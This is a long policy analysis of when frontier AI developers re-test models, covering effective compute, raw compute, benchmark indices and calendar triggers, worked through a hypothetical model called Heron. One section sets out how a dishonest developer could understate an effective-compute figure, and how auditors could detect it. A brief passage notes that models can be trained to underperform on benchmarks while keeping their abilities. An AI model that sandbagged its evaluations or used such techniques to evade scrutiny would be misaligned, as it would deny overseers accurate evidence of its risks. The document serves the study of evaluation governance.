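| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 6x, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | 4x | Six months of fine-tuning and elicitation gains | No fixed size |

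The wording matters more than the table suggests. Anthropic wrote that it "will" test, while Google wrote only that it was "aiming to". *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a forum post from roughly the week after the announcement, objects that Google's framework often uses the word "aim" and never "commit". The post does not object to the size of the step, and it calls the details of the testing plan reasonable.

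OpenAI's second condition, an algorithmic breakthrough, overlaps with its 2x condition. Effective compute is supposed to count such breakthroughs, so a large enough one would meet the 2x condition anyway. OpenAI did not define effective compute or explain why it listed the two conditions separately. The second condition is useful for a breakthrough that helps only after pretraining, or for one so new that a developer may be using it before anyone has trained a ladder of models to find its multiplier.

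*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a narrower version of OpenAI's promise, from a summary in which the company says it will evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". An early forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, interprets the rule as requiring tests at least every 2x in "effective training compute". On either reading, improving a model with new tools after training would not trigger the 2x condition, and OpenAI would have to rely on its more general promise to test as often as needed.

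Anthropic's definition of effective compute also narrowed. The 2023 version counted improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning. From 2024 the definition covered only pretrained models, and the calendar condition covered changes made after pretraining.

### How often the rules call for a test

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the time between tests depends only on the size of the step and the yearly growth:

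months between tests = 12 × ln(step) / ln(yearly growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At 9x a year, a 4x step takes 12 × 1.386 / 2.197, or about 7.6 months. The second column of results uses a rate that Anthropic gives in the same footnote. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a capability threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which the company explains as two years' progress in one. At 9x a year, two years' progress is 9 × 9, or 81x.

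| Step | Months between tests at 9x a year | Months between tests at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4x | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6x | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The intervals halve because the logarithm of 81 is twice the logarithm of 9. Anthropic gave the 9x as an example of baseline progress and did not claim to have measured it. Published estimates of efficiency gains differ so much that the true intervals could be much shorter or longer.

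If effective compute grew 9x a year, the time limits would have triggered most of the tests. Anthropic's original three-month limit would have been reached twice before effective compute grew 4x. The six-month limit in the later policy would also have been reached first, and because every comprehensive assessment restarted the count, steady growth at this rate would never have triggered the compute condition. Effective compute would have to grow 16-fold a year to reach 4x in six months, and 256-fold a year to reach it in three. Google's 6x condition would have been even further from triggering a test under steady growth, provided that fine-tuning was continuous.

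The compute condition is still useful because growth inside a company is not steady. A developer may go months without a new pretrained model and then train one that is far ahead of the last. Heron 2 gains as much effective compute in 90 days as the average rate in Anthropic's example would add in a year. If the developer finished a full assessment of Heron on the day the new run began, a six-month interval would trigger no test during the run, a three-month interval would trigger one at the very end, and the 4x condition would trigger one on day 40.

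The compute condition also adjusts itself if progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 9x a year, a six-month interval allows threefold growth between tests. At 81x a year, it allows ninefold growth, and the developer would have to notice the change and rewrite the policy. A 4x step allows the same growth at either pace and is reached sooner when progress is faster. This is probably the best argument for using effective compute, because a fixed calendar would be most out of date when AI is speeding up AI research. For example, OpenAI listed as one sign of "critical" risk a model that could autonomously find and validate a 2x improvement in compute efficiency. A single discovery by such a model could provide almost a whole testing interval's worth of growth.

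The argument is weaker for progress that doesn't come from pretraining. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* later said that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs.

The size of the step affects how often and when a developer tests during a single run. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer counting from Heron would test Heron 2 around days 20, 40 and 80. Anthropic's rule would lead to one test, on day 40, because the run would end before the next step, at 16x. Google's rule would also lead to one test, on day 60, two-thirds of the way through the run.

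### Stopping at 1x

In October 2024, Anthropic also began using effective compute to limit which models it would train. Anthropic promised that if a model needed the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard and the company could not apply that standard immediately, it would not train any other model with as much effective compute as that model or more. The standard is a set of protections meant to stop most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

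Anthropic would monitor each new model during pretraining and compare it with the one that needed protection. If the new model matched it, Anthropic would pause training until the security standard was in place and it had established that the standard was sufficient for the new model. Safeguards against misuse by customers could wait until release, since customers would have no access to the model before then.

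Suppose the developer's tests show that Heron needs stronger security, which will take four months to install. Heron 2's run would then have to stop on day 10, after using a ninth of its planned compute. The developer would do better to postpone the run than to start it and leave the chips idle once it stops.

Both rules use effective compute, but for different decisions. At 4x, the model has changed so much that an earlier reassuring result is weak evidence, and the developer needs to test again. The 1x rule applies after an alarming result. If Heron is dangerous enough to need protection, a model with the same effective compute probably is too, and the developer can act on that without another expensive round of testing. Waiting for 4x would mean holding a second, more capable model that the company already had good reason to think it could not protect.

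For the model that first needed protection, the rule allowed interim measures that provided the same assurance, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If Anthropic could find no adequate interim measure, it would delete the weights, which it expected to have to do rarely.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic applied the 4x rule in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1, an update of Claude Opus 4. It had comprehensively assessed Opus 4 before releasing it that May. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 had less than 4x the effective compute of Opus 4, and less than six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation gains had accumulated, so neither condition for requiring new evaluations was met.

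The company ran some anyway, to track progress and check its assumptions. It used only automated tests, and left out those on which earlier models had already scored too high for the result to be informative. There were no uplift trials and no expert red-teaming, and government partners did not test the model before release. Anthropic also skipped one of its two suites of AI research tasks and a survey of its own staff about their use of the model. These are some of the results:

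| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology (score) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Virology, first long task (score) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Virology, second long task (score) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Speed-up achieved in optimising model training | 2.99x | 2.84x |

Some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly. In creative biology, the models differed by 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.09 either way. Opus 4.1 was somewhat better at software and cybersecurity but worse on several of the AI research tasks. Anthropic concluded that the improvements were incremental, and nothing in these results suggests that the trigger had missed a jump in capabilities.

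The trigger served its purpose by letting the developer run only low-effort automated tests on a minor update and save its biologists and red-teamers for a model that might require expert testing.

The case is weak evidence for effective compute in particular. Anthropic did not publish the model's effective compute relative to Opus 4, so readers cannot tell whether it was 1.1x or 3.9x. It was also an easy case, because almost any measure of capability would have put the two models close together. The tests that Anthropic left out were also the ones that come closest to measuring real help with a weapon. The calendar condition may have mattered more in practice than the 4x threshold. The two models were about three months apart, so under the original policy a new round of testing would have been due around the time of the release.

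The 1x rule did not prevent this either. Anthropic had placed Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and did the same with Opus 4.1.

### Are the steps too wide?

The multiples that companies chose seem to have been round guesses. Three companies with the same problem chose 2x, 4x and 6x within eight months of one another, and none published a derivation. Anthropic explained why its buffer was larger than its interval, but not why the interval was 4x.

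A critic can accept that the step size is a guess and still think 6x is too wide. The wider the step, the more the developer relies on capabilities improving smoothly between tests. While effective compute grows 100-fold, a 2x rule requires six tests, a 4x rule three and a 6x rule two. If a dangerous skill appears abruptly, a developer that tests only twice may not catch it until the model is well past the threshold.

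The reply is that the size of the step between tests should be judged together with how early the tests give warning. Google planned to use "early warning evaluations", each with a pass mark that shows when a model may reach a threshold before the next round of tests. It would design them so that it was confident a model would reach the pass mark before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reproduces a passage of the announcement in which the company promised to run these tests often enough to have notice before a model reached the threshold. On this view, a wide step is safe as long as the pass mark is at least one full step below the threshold. A 6x step with the pass mark at a sixth of the threshold's effective compute is then as safe as a 2x step with the pass mark at half.

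The logic is sound, but it leaves very little time. Suppose Heron just fails to set off Google's alarm, which sits exactly 6x below the threshold. Heron 2 is next tested on day 60, the same day it reaches the threshold, so the developer has no time to run the test or act on the result unless training stops at once. Anthropic's 4x step and 6x buffer left 20 days. Google could have fixed this by setting its alarm further below the threshold. Its wording allowed for that, since Google asked for a pass before the 6x point and promised an "adequate" buffer, but it never specified a buffer larger than 6x.

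The two allowances can also add up. A model might gain 5x in effective compute and two months of fine-tuning since its last test. Neither amount requires a new test under Google's rule, but together they could increase the model's capabilities more than either buffer was designed to cover. Anthropic's rules had the same gap.

A wider step also makes the alarm harder to design. To set an alarm one step ahead, the developer must know how a model will score on a test when it still needs 6x more effective compute before it could help someone build a weapon. That is harder to predict than across a 2x step, because more can change in between. The reply therefore replaces the problem of when to test with the problem of designing the tests, which is what led Anthropic to drop its fixed buffer. Wide steps remain open to objection because they rely on an alarm set far ahead.

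Smaller steps require more testing, which is the main reason not to use 2x everywhere. Anthropic pointed out that models come in discrete sizes and take effort to evaluate in the middle of training. It reduced the work by allowing tests in stages. A model might first answer a simple set of multiple-choice questions and undergo the thorough evaluation only if it did well.

The objection that the numbers are arbitrary is easier to answer, because a developer has to pick some interval and three months is no less arbitrary than 4x. It matters more whether the developer will change a number that turns out to be wrong, and Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for that. If an alarm went off much too early, with more than 6x still to go, Anthropic would write new evaluations and update the policy before training continued. If a model crossed a threshold during training, the company would lock down access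 to the weights, consider deleting them, and then revise the policy, for instance by testing more often. The policy also suggested that higher safety levels might call for a test at every 2x.

If a model came out just below a threshold, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual 4x increase in effective compute until stronger safeguards were ready. This allowed a smaller increase when a large one would be most dangerous, but it left the decision to one person's discretion.

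## The case for counting raw compute, and what outsiders can check

Only Anthropic could tell whether a model had reached its 4x trigger, because only Anthropic had the scaling ladder and the loss measurements. Raw training compute is a cruder measure, but a regulator or the company that rents out the chips can check it. A developer could use it as a trigger by re-testing whenever a new model's training compute reaches some multiple of the last tested model's.

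### What raw compute offers

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that governments should use training compute to pick out the models that need a closer look. Most of its reasons apply equally to a trigger for re-testing.

A developer can calculate training compute before the run starts. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training Heron 2 with 300 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute depends on how well the model performs, which the developer can only forecast before training.

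A large training run also leaves evidence that outsiders can check. An Nvidia A100 chip, Heim and Koessler's example, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, training the first Heron would take 5,300 chips ten weeks, and in practice longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. Renting newer chips for the run would cost about $7 million, at what Heim and Koessler call an optimistic price. The owner of the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's architecture or data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the concentrated supply chain for chips as another reason why compute is practical to govern.

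Training compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do badly on a benchmark while keeping its abilities, but cutting training compute without changing the recipe produces a weaker model.

The rules for counting compute are not fully settled. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that no standard method existed, and recommended guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They thought the details hardly mattered when the compute used in the largest runs was growing fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to separate small models from very large ones, but the details matter more for a trigger set at a fourfold increase, because a twofold difference in counting could decide whether a test is due.

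*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives several examples of what the rules leave open. Some models consist of many "experts" but use only a few for any given input, so a developer could count the compute for all of them or only for the active ones. A developer that averages several separately trained models into one could count the compute for all of them or only for the last. For re-testing, it matters most that the developer counts the same way each time, because the trigger depends on a ratio.

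Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, and developers fine-tune the same model many times. But even they would not rely on compute alone to decide when to test again. They suggest re-evaluating improved versions periodically, and whenever those versions amount to a new model family.

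*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) comes closest to proposing raw compute as a trigger for re-testing. It suggests, as a speculative idea, that a regulator could treat a significant change in training compute as one sign that a product needs a new review, for instance when a company updates the AI in a medical device.

### What the laws count

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The total includes compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is much lower, at 10²³ FLOP, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

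President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed that September, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the Californian and EU definitions to set its scope. The company says its own Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

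These thresholds determine which models a law covers, but they work poorly for deciding when a developer should repeat its tests. Heron 2 crosses the EU threshold once, a third of the way through its training run, and every later version is also above it.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, promise to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Developers choose the trigger points but must describe and justify them. The Code's examples are time, training compute, development stages, user access, inference compute and affordances (the tools and permissions a model has). Effective compute is not on the list, but the list is only illustrative, so a developer could still propose it.

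The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The developer must repeat it if there are reasonable grounds to think that something, such as further post-training, new tools or more inference compute, has seriously undermined the case for the model's safety. For its most capable models, the developer must also update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month. None of these conditions depends on compute growing by a set multiple.

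Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation. They thought it could be a better guide to risk than raw compute, depending on the performance measure behind it, but regulators had neither a standard method nor the access they would need to calculate it. They considered it most suitable for use inside companies, and cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples.

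### A fixed line and better algorithms

The main objection to counting raw compute is that developers keep needing less of it to reach the same capability. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model as good as Heron needs 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, well under the EU threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls these efficiency gains the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that developers can also make up for less training compute by using more compute at inference.

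Hooker's evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. In two years, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%. One 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23, easily beat the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These results show how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated, though they rely on general benchmarks and parameter counts and so do not show that small models became dangerous. Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have written them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

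Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker expects too much of a compute threshold. They say its purpose is to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and evaluations then show what safeguards those models need. They also distinguish general progress in algorithms from evasion, since a developer can't simply choose to get the same ability from less compute. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that when crossing the threshold only means registering a model, the worst result of a mistake is some unnecessary paperwork.

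This is a good answer for large models that turn out to be harmless, but it does not help when a capable model falls below the threshold, which is the more serious failure for a safety trigger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* partly addresses this problem by arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. But a developer would still need to know when its own smaller models had caught up.

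The other reply is to lower the line as algorithms improve. The Commission can change the EU line without new legislation, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators everywhere should be able to revise thresholds quickly. In practice, though, the pressure is to raise the line. The think tank interface estimated that the EU line captured about 33 models, while the Code's drafters had meant its strictest rules to apply to 5 to 15 companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have asked the Commission to ensure that the rules cover only the most advanced models, possibly by updating the line.

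Lowering the threshold would keep the capability it marks roughly constant but cover more and more companies. Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures. A percentile keeps the number of covered models manageable, but the threshold rises as the industry uses more compute. If typical training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, a model just under the threshold will have 12 times as much effective compute as one just under it the year before.

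A re-testing trigger avoids part of this dilemma because it compares a developer's models with one another and does not bring in more companies. But adjusting the trigger for better algorithms still requires someone to estimate how fast algorithms are improving. Dividing a compute threshold by three every year has the same effect as multiplying each new model's compute by three for every year that has passed. This is a rough version of effective compute that uses a field-wide average instead of the developer's own compute multiplier.

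Suppose Heron's developer had to use such an average, and it was threefold a year. The Heron 2 run starts about five months after Heron's February test. The adjusted figure reaches 4x on about day 63 of the 90-day run, compared with day 40 for effective compute based on the developer's own multiplier. By day 63 the model has already used up a sixfold safety buffer. Raw compute never reaches 4x, because the whole run uses only three times as much as Heron did.

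In this case, a smaller step of 2x would solve the problem, because with the same average the test would come on about day 34. A developer whose recipe had barely improved would have to run more tests than it needed, but an outsider could work out when each test was due from the training compute, the date and a published average. For a regulator, that is probably better than a more accurate figure it cannot check.

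### Checking an effective-compute figure

To check the figure for Heron 2, an outsider would need the baseline recipe, the results of the small runs, the fitted curve, the held-out text used to measure loss, and the new model's final loss. A developer hoping to avoid a test would want a low figure. The more of this information the developer shares, the better an outsider could detect an understated figure.

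| Type of check | What the developer hands over | What a rival could learn from it | What a dishonest developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's account | The figure and a description of the method | How much the recipe has improved | A curve, baseline or test text chosen to lower the figure |
| Re-running the fit | Compute and loss for each small run, the curve and the final loss | How well the recipe works as models grow | Missing runs, false losses or a mislabelled baseline |
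| Re-running the ablations | Both recipes, the training data and the test text | How to build the model | A full run that used a different recipe |

Heim and Koessler warn that publishing effective compute alongside training compute could expose a company's progress in algorithms. If Heron's developer published a ninefold increase in effective compute and a threefold increase in training compute, any rival could divide the first figure by the second and learn, without any other details, that the new recipe was three times as efficient. Readers could still check only that the developer's explanation made sense.

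Outsiders can check a developer's curve against the results of its small runs. The developer fitted a curve with a floor of 1.70 to Heron's four small runs, and on that curve the Heron 2 checkpoint had 3.4 times Heron's effective compute. If a dishonest developer set the floor at 1.60 and refitted the rest of the curve, the new curve would still pass within about 0.012 of all four points, but it would give the checkpoint only 1.6 times Heron's effective compute.

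An outsider with the four results could spot this by trying other values for the floor. Heron's own loss would be even more useful, because the developer measured 2.00, as the unaltered curve predicts, while the altered curve predicts 1.97. An auditor should therefore ask for the loss of the last full-sized model as well as those of the small ones. Besiroglu and colleagues found a real but unintentional error when they refitted the Chinchilla scaling law.

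An outsider who re-runs the fit can't tell whether the results came from the recipe the developer named. The developer could train the ladder with its new optimiser, worth a factor of 1.4, and call it the old recipe. Every loss would be genuine and the curve would fit well, but Heron 2's final figure would fall from 9 to about 6.4. The curve would predict a loss of 1.985 for Heron instead of 2.00, and the developer could blame such a small gap on extrapolation.

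To catch that, an outsider would have to repeat the experiments, including the ablations, which are runs that remove or replace one part of a recipe at a time. The four runs on Heron's ladder take 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about 1% of the compute used to train Heron, and would cost less than $80,000 for each recipe at Heim and Koessler's rental price. The obstacle is secrecy, because the outsider would need the code, the settings and the training data. An auditor could work on the developer's own machines so that none of this material left the building, but would still learn the developer's methods.

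Even then, the auditor would know only what the two recipes do in small runs. The developer might have used a third recipe for the full run, or submitted a weaker checkpoint for measurement. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a tool, developed by Choi and colleagues in 2023, for verifying what data a model was trained on. The tool requires snapshots and checkpoints from the training run, so the developer would have to save them and let the auditor see them.

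An auditor could do without most of these secrets by replacing the developer's baseline with its own. The auditor would train a ladder of models with a public recipe, keep the test text private, and ask only to measure the new model's loss on that text. The developer couldn't tune the baseline or choose flattering text, and every company's figure would be in the same units. Heim and Koessler hope for something similar, suggesting that a standard measure of effective compute could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

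This would work best for finished models. For a test during training, the auditor would need access to checkpoints from before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A public recipe is also likely to be less efficient than the developer's, so the auditor would have to extend the recipe's curve even further beyond the small runs. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to hand over the right checkpoint.

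### What developers disclose

For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic gave neither the effective-compute figure nor the ladder behind it, so readers could not even check the fit.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives outsiders more access, but to different information. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and may redact trade secrets, including details of its training methods. It must get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review, and Anthropic says it is working towards regular reviews.

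Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may criticise Anthropic, but they may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, which would let the public estimate even raw compute. The policy's list of what a Risk Report must contain includes evaluations, safeguards and Anthropic's reasoning about risk, but not training compute or effective compute. Reviewers could therefore do their job well without checking an effective-compute figure.

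Anthropic also plans to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it followed its main procedures. Such a review could confirm that a company calculated effective compute when it was supposed to, but not that the result was correct.

The EU's AI Office is better placed to check. Under the Code, it receives each developer's report on a model, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. The report must explain any important changes to the risks, and the Code's examples include new scaling laws and architectures that use compute much more efficiently. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a separate form on which developers record compute and energy use, which the AI Office can request. From the two documents, the AI Office could learn a model's raw compute and some of the reasons its recipe is more efficient. To calculate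 the compute multiplier, it would also need the small-run results, which are not among the Code's examples.

### What hardware can show

Hardware records can support a developer's figure for raw compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* describes proposals that would require data centres to verify the identity of anyone renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the rules. A California bill with such a requirement, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

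Turning chip time into operations takes some guesswork. If an outsider doesn't know whether the chips ran at 30% or 50% of their top speed, the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.7. The developer might also have used some of that chip time for other experiments. A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to confirm the records. Hooker also doubts that anyone could trace a run spread across many owners' machines.

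None of this evidence measures improvements in algorithms, because an hour of chip use leaves the same record whether the training method is old or new. For Heron 2, the records could confirm the threefold increase in training compute but not the compute multiplier.

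## The case for triggering on measured capability, dates and releases

Training compute and effective compute both describe what went into a model. A developer can also give the model the same tests as last time and see whether it does better. By July 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all turned to these comparisons, along with fixed dates and product releases, to decide when to re-test. None of their main safety policies still called for a test at a set multiple of effective compute.

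### Comparing scores instead of recipes

A trigger based on measured capability can detect improvements that effective compute misses. Suppose Heron correctly answered 41% of 300 questions about planning laboratory experiments in February, and 58% after its April fine-tuning. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 8 percentage points on that many questions, so the model has almost certainly improved. Under Anthropic's later definition, its effective compute has not changed, because the developer has not repeated the pretraining.

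The comparison doesn't require a baseline recipe, scaling ladder or extrapolation. The developer can run it on the finished assistant, with its tools attached and as much inference compute as customers will get. If the questions are public, anyone with access to the released model can repeat the comparison. The questions can also relate much more directly to the threat than a loss measured on scientific text does.

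The compute rule had also worked less well than intended. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the original policy and reported that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the 6x buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, so nobody could check the 4x interval against the buffer in that domain. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need quantitative predictions later.

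A developer that runs its least demanding tests on every model doesn't need a separate figure, such as effective compute, to decide when to run them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides testing into two tiers. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and for each one OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model the framework covers before deploying it, and its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can then ask for a deep dive. A developer working this way only has to decide when to run the more demanding tests, and by then it has some scores to go on.

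The weak point is that the automated tests are proxies too. If a model stays below the preset scores, the group may recommend no further action and miss a dangerous skill that the tests don't cover.

### How the multiples disappeared

Google was the first to drop its number, removing the 6x step in February 2025, less than nine months after announcing it. Google wrote instead that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", as well as any that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities". It explained in footnotes why it had removed a threshold for autonomy and changed its process for deployment safeguards, but gave no reason in the section on testing for removing the 6x.

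The word "regularly" set only a vague requirement, and that September Google replaced it with a firmer one. Google would assess a new frontier model before first deploying it outside the company, and reassess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

The April 2026 version explains how Google decides. When a post-training run ends, the company carries out a "material capability change assessment" on various checkpoints. It considers which model each one came from, its size, the types of data it handles (such as text, images or sound) and its scores on general benchmarks. If the model has improved materially, Google asks whether the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and it may run a light version of its early warning tests to find out. It carries out a full assessment only if the improvement could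 undermine those reasons.

Google compares each version with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment, rather than with the last release. This is sensible because a series of small updates could otherwise add up to a large change without any one of them counting as material.

OpenAI's 2x rule disappeared in April 2025. In its place, OpenAI said the framework would apply to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that its existing safeguards did not address. Its examples are:

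- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agentic system, meaning one that acts on its own, that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use it
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it
- an update or a distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

The change log lists twelve changes, but dropping the 2x rule is not among them. The most likely reason for dropping it is that models were sometimes improving without major new training runs, and a rule based on growth in training would miss those gains.

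Anthropic kept its 4x rule longest, until it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic issues Risk Reports every three to six months and also publishes a separate analysis of a model in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automating research. It then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

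These duties require Anthropic to publish an analysis, whereas the 4x rule required it to run tests. In practice Anthropic will probably have to run tests anyway, because it could hardly analyse a much more capable model without them.

| Company | Multiple | Version that dropped it | Reason given in that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 6x | February 2025 | None in the section on testing |
| OpenAI | 2x | April 2025 | None in the change log |
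| Anthropic | 4x | February 2026 | The change log mentions only a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation |

The new rules differ most clearly in how they treat Heron's April fine-tuning, the tools added to it in June, and the training of Heron 2.

| Event | Anthropic's rule until February 2026 | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
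| Fine-tuning in April | Test once six months of gains have built up | Change assessment when the run ends | Separate analysis if the released version is significantly more capable | Test if the gain is unexpectedly large |
| Search tool and more inference compute in June | Test once six months of gains have built up | No fixed point | Next Risk Report | Test if the new features make the earlier findings out of date |
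| Pretraining of Heron 2 from July | Test at 4x, on day 40 | No fixed point until post-training ends | No fixed point until deployment | Test a checkpoint if forecasts suggest a severe risk |

Of the new rules, Google's catches the fine-tuning soonest, and only OpenAI's clearly covers the search tool. But all three companies gave up a fixed test in the middle of pretraining.

### Putting a number on general capability

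Google's assessment uses general benchmarks, but a developer can't simply average the scores. A 60% score on a hard benchmark may show more capability than a 90% score on an easy one, and different models have often been tested on different benchmarks.

A capability index solves this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

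score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. A computer searches for the values of A, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once. A benchmark is rated as hard if models that score well on other benchmarks score badly on it. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

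The predictions depend only on the gaps between ability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. Whoever builds the index therefore has to set the scale, for instance by giving fixed scores to two reference models.

Suppose Heron has an ability of 150 in February and 157 in June, and s is 0.1. Its expected score rises from 50% to 67% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, but only from 98.2% to 99.1% on one with a difficulty of 110. The same improvement hardly shows on the easier benchmark.

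Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a three-month interval between tests is worth 3.5 points and a six-month interval 7. If effective compute grew 9x a year over the same period, as in Anthropic's example, a 4x step would be worth about 9 points:

14 × ln(4) / ln(9) ≈ 8.8

A developer could therefore promise a full round of tests whenever a model scored 7 points higher than the last one fully tested. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, that would mean testing about every six months. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, testing would happen every three months without a change to the policy. A trigger based on an index can adjust to the pace of progress, which was the appeal of effective compute, and it also counts gains from post-training. None of the three companies' policies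 sets such a threshold.

Anthropic does use the rate of general progress for another purpose, to define its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. To meet the threshold, the rate must be double what Anthropic expected and double the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models developed without significant help from AI. AI's own contribution must also plausibly explain much of the increase.

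However, a general index can miss a dangerous improvement in a single field. If a model improves sharply in virology and nowhere else, its index score may barely change. A developer could build a separate index for each field, but each index would need enough good benchmarks in its field, and small changes in its score would be less reliable.

### Dates and releases

A date is the easiest trigger to check. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its three-month limit. An outsider who knew the two dates could have worked that out without access to the model, but could never have checked the 4x condition without it.

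Testing on time is weak evidence that the tests are good. Anthropic said it used the three extra days to improve elicitation, which made the evaluations better. In the same review, it disclosed that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Still, a company that tests on time without such techniques may get a reassuring result that it shouldn't trust.

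The effect of rushing on quality might justify Anthropic's move to a six-month interval, though a three-day delay alone would not. At the recent pace, models could improve by about 7 index points between tests instead of 3.5. That seems reasonable if the developer has another trigger for sudden jumps, as Anthropic did with its 4x rule, but it would be much harder to defend with a calendar alone.

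The current schedule also leaves gaps. An Anthropic Risk Report covers its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic starts using a model internally the day after that date, and publishes the next report six months after the last, almost seven months can pass before a report covers the model. The separate analyses are meant to cover the serious cases, but they apply only if Anthropic judges that the risks are significantly greater.

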